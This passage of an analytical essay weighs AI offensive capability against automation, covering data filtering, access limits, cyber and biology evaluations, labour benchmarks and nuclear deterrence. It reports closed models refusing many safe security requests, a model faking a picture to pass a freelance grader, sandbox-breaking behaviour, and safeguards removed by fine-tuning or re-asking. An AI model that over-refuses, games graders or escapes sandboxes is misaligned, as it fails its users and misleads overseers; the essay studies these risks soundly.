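When the danger lies in particular facts, developers can try to keep those facts out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8 per cent of the documents. A gentler version, used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

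The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions without answer choices, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected text. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text.

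But the filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied passages. The models were also small, and the test measured knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make them.

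Ten thousand steps is also a weak barrier. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable text could undo the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think the text would be hard to get. The dataset they used cost over $200,000 to produce, including its test questions and companion sets, and a truly dangerous one would take rarer expertise.

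In some fields, data removed from a model's training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The largest models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but no worse with other proteins. Training on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. The filter also worked unevenly, with most of the measured loss in retroviruses and almost none in the family that includes influenza.

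Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. A developer who really removed medicine would give up automating a whole profession, so the method is attractive only where the dangerous facts are a small part of a field. Removing the riskiest parts of virology would hinder some research on vaccines and treatments, but hardly any ordinary jobs would become harder to automate.

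Cybersecurity may have no small, separate body of knowledge that could be filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies. If exploit-building comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, as Carlini and colleagues say, a filter would have to remove much of what makes a model a good programmer. That would be a large loss for AI companies, because software development is one of the first occupations they hope to automate.

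### Restricting who can use a model

A developer can instead keep the dangerous skills and limit who has access to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small group of companies and software maintainers through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. It has since released one model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also limits the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

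Early access did produce results. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. Repairs were slower, and when Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because Anthropic wanted people to check the most severe ones before reporting them.

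This approach gives up little automation across the economy, since few jobs involve building exploits. Most of the loss is in security work. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. Refusals also hindered the response to a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Leading closed models refused to help with important parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

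Attackers can make the same switch. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can usually train away its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused security tasks but complied when asked again. Restricting a closed model therefore limits attackers only until an open-weight model catches up.

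Estimates of that delay vary. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, gives a newer cybersecurity figure of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This casts doubt on whether the gap is steadily narrowing, but it does not show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

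The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still well behind the best closed American models. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

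*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that nobody can now restrict powerful offensive skills to well-meaning users. That is probably right over a few years, but a six-month delay still matters if defenders use it to repair the most important systems. This is difficult because they have to finish in time, then do it again when the next frontier model finds flaws that the last one missed.

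Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and each fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even a defender who finds a flaw first may therefore have little time to get the update onto users' machines before someone exploits it.

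### Building AI without an ingredient of danger

Some researchers would change the kind of AI that people build rather than what it knows. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, instead of a single agent pursuing long-term goals. One service might design a circuit and another test it. Together, he argued, the services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services.

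In principle, this design loses no automation, but in practice somebody has to divide up the work, pass results from one service to the next and notice when a job has gone wrong. Many managers and office workers do this for a living, and a business that wanted to automate their tasks would be tempted to link the services into something much like an agent. The design also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. For example, a service that only looks for flaws in software would be bounded in Drexler's sense, but an attacker could still use it.

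Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he warns against building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AI with only one or two of these properties can remain a tool. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives, and an AI adviser with expert knowledge of every subject is less threatening if a person has to carry out each recommendation.

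Aguirre would give up the general-purpose digital worker, which an employer could assign to almost any office job and leave to work unsupervised. Specialised systems could still replace people in jobs with a narrow set of tasks, and advisers could make the remaining workers much more productive. That might be enough for broad automation, but more of it would depend on building a separate system for each kind of work. In return, long attacks would need more human effort. This protection is weaker if the adviser's weights are public, because a programmer can write software that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its answers. Carlini and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic used such software to have Mythos Preview turn flaws into exploits without human intervention.

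Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, goes further and proposes AI with no agency at all, meaning that it would not pursue goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI that would form theories to explain data and answer questions about them, stating how uncertain its answers were. It could speed up research, including research on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do.

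On its own, Scientist AI would automate much less than the other designs. It could work out why a payment had failed, but a person or another program would have to issue the refund. Most jobs include many such actions, so an economy that used only Scientist AI would still need a great many workers. Using it as a guardrail for agents would recover much of the lost automation, but safety would then depend on how reliably it recognised dangerous actions. The design is mainly a response to loss of control and does little to prevent misuse by people. An accurate answer about a program's vulnerabilities helps an attacker even if the system has no goals, so a developer would still have to decide who may ask.

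## Which has advanced further so far, automation or offensive capability?

Automation and offensive capability have both advanced quickly in tests. By November 2026 the best AI models could take over a simulated company network unaided and complete about two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Progress in actual use is harder to compare, because surveys track how many firms have adopted AI but nobody keeps a similar count of what attackers do with it.

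### Cyberattacks

To test whether a model can take over a whole company network, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a 32-step simulated attack, the same one on which DeepSeek's V4-Pro did poorly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control equipment, that no earlier model had finished.

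The network was an easy target because the model started with a foothold inside it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The test may have understated the model's ability, since performance was still improving when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

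AISI also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI expects it to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. The time horizon almost triples in a year at the slower rate and grows almost sixfold at the faster one.

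Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because AISI is running out of difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Most of the task lengths are also experts' estimates rather than measured times. Still, the earlier trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

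OpenAI has tested its models on better-protected targets. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had first treated a model as High, the level below, only in February.

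Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra took control far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke into a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

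These are harder targets than AISI's undefended network, but the results don't show that Astra could bring down a country's power grid. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, but its definition requires success against many systems, so the designation rests partly on the company's judgement. A real attacker would also have to get someone to open the malicious file, avoid detection, and do damage that the victim could not quickly repair. OpenAI's caution set it back by delaying parts of Astra's development and release, though a reputation for dangerous skill may also be good marketing.

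Scores have kept rising since then. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. The model may have learned about some of these in training, so its results on Firefox are better evidence. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said the model roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for new flaws, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler ones to find.

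### Biological weapons and persuasion

In biology tests so far, AI has helped more with planning than with laboratory work. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, and its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at some hard laboratory tasks.

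*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial of the manual work, found no clear benefit from AI. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole process, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

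The trial therefore provides some evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but a moderate one is still possible. It provides little evidence about later models, and by October 2026 nobody had published a similar trial using them.

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons either. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants working on it said they could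 not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model.

But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision, but wants to know what result would have changed it. Outsiders can see the scores rise from one model to the next, but can't tell how close the scores are to the threshold because it hasn't been stated.

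AI has also overtaken trained people at some kinds of persuasion, which an attacker could use for fraud or political manipulation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, although they could reply that donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests. The result also doesn't show that AI could persuade an official to hand over a password, or change the views of a whole population that was also hearing from rival AI systems.

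### Completing whole projects

The nearest equivalent for productive work comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. Its best-known figure is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026 and Mythos Preview at least 16. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because, like AISI, it has too few tasks that long. If a model completes nearly all of METR's tasks, METR cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

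The trend before that point is more informative. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cyberattacks. Offensive and productive skills therefore grew at a similar pace where researchers measured them in much the same way. That fits the overlap between finding flaws and repairing them, but software engineering is only a small part of the economy.

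The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in October 2025, when the best AI agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. The index consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed through the online marketplace Upwork. One was to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, and another was to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median completion time of 11.5 hours. Three human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

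The best score had risen to 15.8 per cent by July 2026. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best score has therefore doubled about four times in just over a year. The next four models scored between 17 and 21 per cent, so the record depends on one unusually strong system. The score also cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and nobody knows how hard the remaining projects will be.

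Part of the early rise came from better test conditions. The original tests allowed up to $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, had raised the limit to $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. It also gave the models up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that it added a second agent, which criticises the work until the agent approves it or the money runs out. Better conditions are less likely to explain the latest jump, since Fable 5.1, released only about two months before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9 per cent.

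The index also casts doubt on time horizons as a measure of broad automation. On these projects, AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the human completion time rises, whereas they would fall if longer jobs were harder for AI. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly. A model that can write software for 16 hours may still fail at a short job of another kind.

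Checking the work is difficult too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it faked an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. An employer who used AI for such work would need someone to inspect every result, and the time spent on inspection would reduce the savings.

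A score of 41 per cent also doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of remote work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude physical labour, dealing with clients and work whose results take months to judge. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on such tests to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can take over a whole profession. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, their Epoch AI colleague Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

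The models are further behind at physical work, but they are improving there too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9 per cent on a robotics test, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the test itself. The test was done in simulation, so it doesn't show how well the model would control a robot in a real kitchen or laboratory.

### Use by firms and effects on workers

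Far fewer firms use AI than could. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over the eight months to mid-2026. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that has reorganised around it, so it is better evidence of how widely AI has spread than of how much work it does.

Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies may be paying for a transition that will bring profits later, competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to customers, or many of the projects may not work. A survey of executives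 can't easily distinguish these explanations.

Software development shows how a large gain at one stage can shrink before it reaches customers. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, combine the pieces, test the result and find people who want it. Writing code faster may only leave more code waiting for these steps, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Some of the extra code may also go into internal tools or maintenance, which download counts would not capture.

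The market on Upwork, the source of the Remote Labor Index projects, changed before AI could complete many whole projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, and their hourly rates became more predictive.

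When that study ended, the best agents could complete only about 4 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Clients may have used AI for part of the work, done small jobs themselves with its help, or settled for lower quality. AI can therefore affect a market well before it can replace the people in it. Demand has not fallen everywhere, though. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, conducted with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects, although both companies benefit if freelancers see AI as a source of work.

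The clearest sign that AI may be harming workers is among those at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. One would expect this gap if AI were doing the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners.

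These jobs may have been heading for a slump even without AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. ChatGPT appeared the same year, so simple before-and-after comparisons can't separate the causes, and hiring cuts tend to hurt young applicants first. A gap that kept widening long after interest rates stopped rising would be better evidence for AI's role, especially if it appeared in exposed jobs outside the technology industry. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would be limited to one age group in certain occupations, and the researchers found no widespread displacement.

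### Comparing the records

The measures have different scales, so the table is a guide to the direction of change and not a scoreboard.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensive capability** | | | |
| 32-step simulated network attack | No model finished before April 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026 | No active defenders |
| Doubling time for length of cyber tasks | 8 months, estimated in November 2025 | 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 | Few long tasks |
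| OpenAI's cybersecurity level | High in February 2026 | Critical in September 2026 | Partly the company's own judgement |
| Novices completing a virus-building process | 7% without AI | 5% with AI | Models from mid-2025 |
| **Task performance** | | | |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 | Self-contained digital projects |
| **Use and effects** | | | |
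| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% eight months later | Ignores how much they use it |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 | Survey answers |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 | Does not show why |

Even two tests of the same model don't settle which skill advanced more, because the answer depends on whether we compare successes or failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are a single model, as the 5.1 versions were. From version 5.1 to version 5.2, the share of freelance projects completed rose from 17.9 to 41.3 per cent, while the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered rose from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent. Automation seems to have advanced much more by this measure, but offence looks faster when we compare failures, because the share of missed vulnerabilities fell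 by about half and the share of failed projects fell by less than a third.

The same success rate is also more useful to an attacker than to an employer. If a model has a 3 in 10 chance of taking over a network on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The attacker will know when an attempt works and may lose little from the failures. A business that hands over five different projects needs all five done properly, and has to pay someone to find the bad ones. The attacker's advantage shrinks against a defended network, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and later attempts may fail for the same reason. Still, AI can become useful for some attacks while it is too unreliable to replace an employee.

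The attack tests measure what a model can do, usually with a generous budget and expert help, while the adoption surveys measure what firms have already done, so comparing the two can't show that offence is years ahead. Part of the gap exists because firms take time to put AI to use. The surveys from August 2026 describe firms that were choosing and installing AI before Fable 5.2 existed, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 20 per cent. Attackers may also face delays, since they have to obtain good models, learn to use them and choose targets. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can breach a real company, but a single incident can't show how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do.

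Delay does not explain the whole gap, however. Some of it comes from the models' own limits, which better management would not fix. Fable 5.2 still failed at 58.7 per cent of the freelance projects, and none of the models that Epoch AI tested could match an employee, even though Epoch was ready to put them to work.

Cyber offence has probably come closer to meeting the definition of offensive capability than automation has to meeting the definition of broad automation. The best models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, a skill few people have, while broad automation requires AI to do a large share of the work in most occupations. In biology there is much less reason to think offence is ahead, because the evidence that AI helps with planning is stronger than the evidence that it helps with making a weapon. This gives some support to the view that strong offensive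 capability will arrive before broad automation, but mainly in cybersecurity.

None of these results shows a decisive strategic advantage. Finding a flaw in a browser or taking over a small, undefended network is very different from disabling a rival state's armed forces and preventing it from striking back. The tests also left out opponents with comparable AI, who could repair their systems or attack in return.

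## Would strong offensive capability be decisive?

AI could make attacks much easier without putting anyone in a position to rule the world. People discussing offensive capability often conflate three thresholds: AI that helps a small group do mass harm, AI that gives one state a military edge, and AI that gives a single actor a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, only a decisive strategic advantage rules out the intermediate outcome, though either of the other two might end it later.

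### Mass harm, military edge and dominance

A small group needs far less capability to cause mass harm than to win a war. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step in making a dangerous weapon to people without expertise. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) adds that armed groups could use AI as a cheap alternative to guided munitions, which once only superpowers had.

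The political scientist James Fearon expects AGI's most worrying effect on national security to be that it could let anyone make and release a deadly, infectious pathogen. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House essay collection, he argues that some of the world's 8 billion people would certainly try if they could. States have reason to hold back because their enemies can retaliate and a plague might reach their own people, but a group with no territory has less to lose. Such groups have so far also struggled to produce and deliver an agent in quantity, but that would matter less if AI helped them design one that spread by itself.

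The intermediate outcome could survive one such attack, and perhaps several. It probably wouldn't survive frequent attacks, because governments might withdraw capable AI from general use, and a severe enough pandemic could wreck the automated economy.

Mitre expects AI to affect long-standing contests in warfare, such as hiding versus finding and precision versus numbers. He notes that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "subnuclear superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. These could give their owner sweeping advantages but would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact.

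Fearon argues that even a huge military advantage has limited use against a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The militarily weaker side can still win if its government cares more about what is at stake.

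Most countries, however, have no nuclear weapons. A neighbour with an offensive advantage could conquer them unless a nuclear power protected them. The intermediate outcome could therefore last among the great powers while smaller states lost territory or independence.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) set two conditions for AI to give a military advantage that is decisive even against great powers. AI has to improve military capability very rapidly or in a sudden leap, because rivals could otherwise develop their own AI and keep up. It also has to undermine existing deterrents, above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They assume rather than argue that AI will meet these conditions, to show that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous even if its supporters were right about how powerful superintelligence would be.

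### The case for decisiveness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for both conditions. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts from the idea that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. If they worked on weapons, he argues, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

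Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the coalition in numbers, and had had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

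He adds that once AI can run robots, robot factories could multiply and the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. The leader would soon have more weapons as well as better ones, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

The most important step would be overcoming nuclear deterrents. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Drones the size of mice could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the nuclear forces. The leader could also have thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy still managed to launch. He also allows for inventions nobody can yet describe in detail, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. He concludes that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far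 beyond it in that time.

Mitre is more tentative. He asks senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people. A state with such a model might carry out what he calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim completely unable to strike back in cyberspace. He says this could upset the military balance in important regions. But a victim that had lost its cyber forces could still have nuclear missiles, so the attacker would gain a military edge but not a decisive strategic advantage.

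Aschenbrenner's historical examples are also weaker evidence about a conflict with a nuclear power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking nuclear retaliation. His example of missile defence is an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. About three got through, which would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads.

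### Forces that survive a first strike

According to Fearon, nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy enemy cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To reverse that change, an attacker would have to either destroy practically all the enemy's weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. He thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Even if the chance for each launcher is 99.9 per cent, at least one survives about one time in ten.

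This calculation treats each launcher separately, but the attacker might disable many at once by breaking into the system that commands them. Fearon accepts that AI might find new ways to do this, but he expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would therefore have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. States can also isolate their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

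The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, because it would involve thousands of steps that nobody had ever tried together against a real enemy. AI might produce a better simulation, but a leader would have no good way to tell whether the simulation's estimate of success was accurate or badly misleading.

The other side would meanwhile make the task harder. It could add decoys, or build missiles that change course at random. It could keep submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Hidden bombs and hastily built launch systems would preserve deterrence, but they would bring serious new risks of accident and theft.

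Fearon acknowledges that his argument fails if AI can take control of the minds of the people who run nuclear forces. AI that persuades people to donate money is a long way from that, but the exception shows that the argument depends heavily on which abilities a superintelligence is assumed to have. He objects that if only the laws of physics limit a superintelligence's powers, people can always imagine a new threat to defeat each new defence.

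Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that our speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different levels of AI. Fearon's argument is strong if AI improves known sensors, drones and missiles, but much weaker if it invents weapons nobody has thought of. If AI levels off once it can do most jobs, his argument applies to most of the capabilities that matter. If stability instead means that the political order survives while AI keeps improving, people would have to trust that each new generation of AI also left deterrence intact.

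Fear of a first strike could also be dangerous even if such a strike weren't feasible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might be quicker to fire in a crisis if they wrongly believed their weapons were vulnerable. The intermediate outcome could then end in a war that gave nobody a decisive advantage.

### From design to working weapon

Even an excellent design for a drone swarm is no use in war until someone builds the drones. Fearon points out that this takes factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions, often by organisations with different goals. The army then has to learn to use the new weapon. In the Gulf War, the coalition's advantage came from equipment it had already built and trained with. A one-year lead in AI research matters much less if turning designs into armed forces takes five years.

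Aschenbrenner would answer that robots could do the building. They may eventually, but existing industry would have to build the first robot factories, and rivals could see many of them going up. The delay could also help the leading state, because new submarines and decoys take time to build too. If the leader could expand its industry much faster, it might deploy new weapons before its rival had finished these countermeasures.

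Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay because they need no new factories, so they are the most likely source of a sudden advantage. Fearon takes seriously the possibility that a state could use AI to shut down its enemy's command systems while clearing all intruders out of its own. This could greatly help its conventional forces, at least for a short time. If both sides had such AI, the effect might be the reverse, since neither could be sure its own systems would work when it attacked.

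He expects AI to favour defenders on land. Better sensors and more accurate weapons help both sides, but attackers have to expose themselves to take ground. Early adopters could still win marginal territory. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and have helped Ukraine hold back Russia.

### Rivals with similar AI

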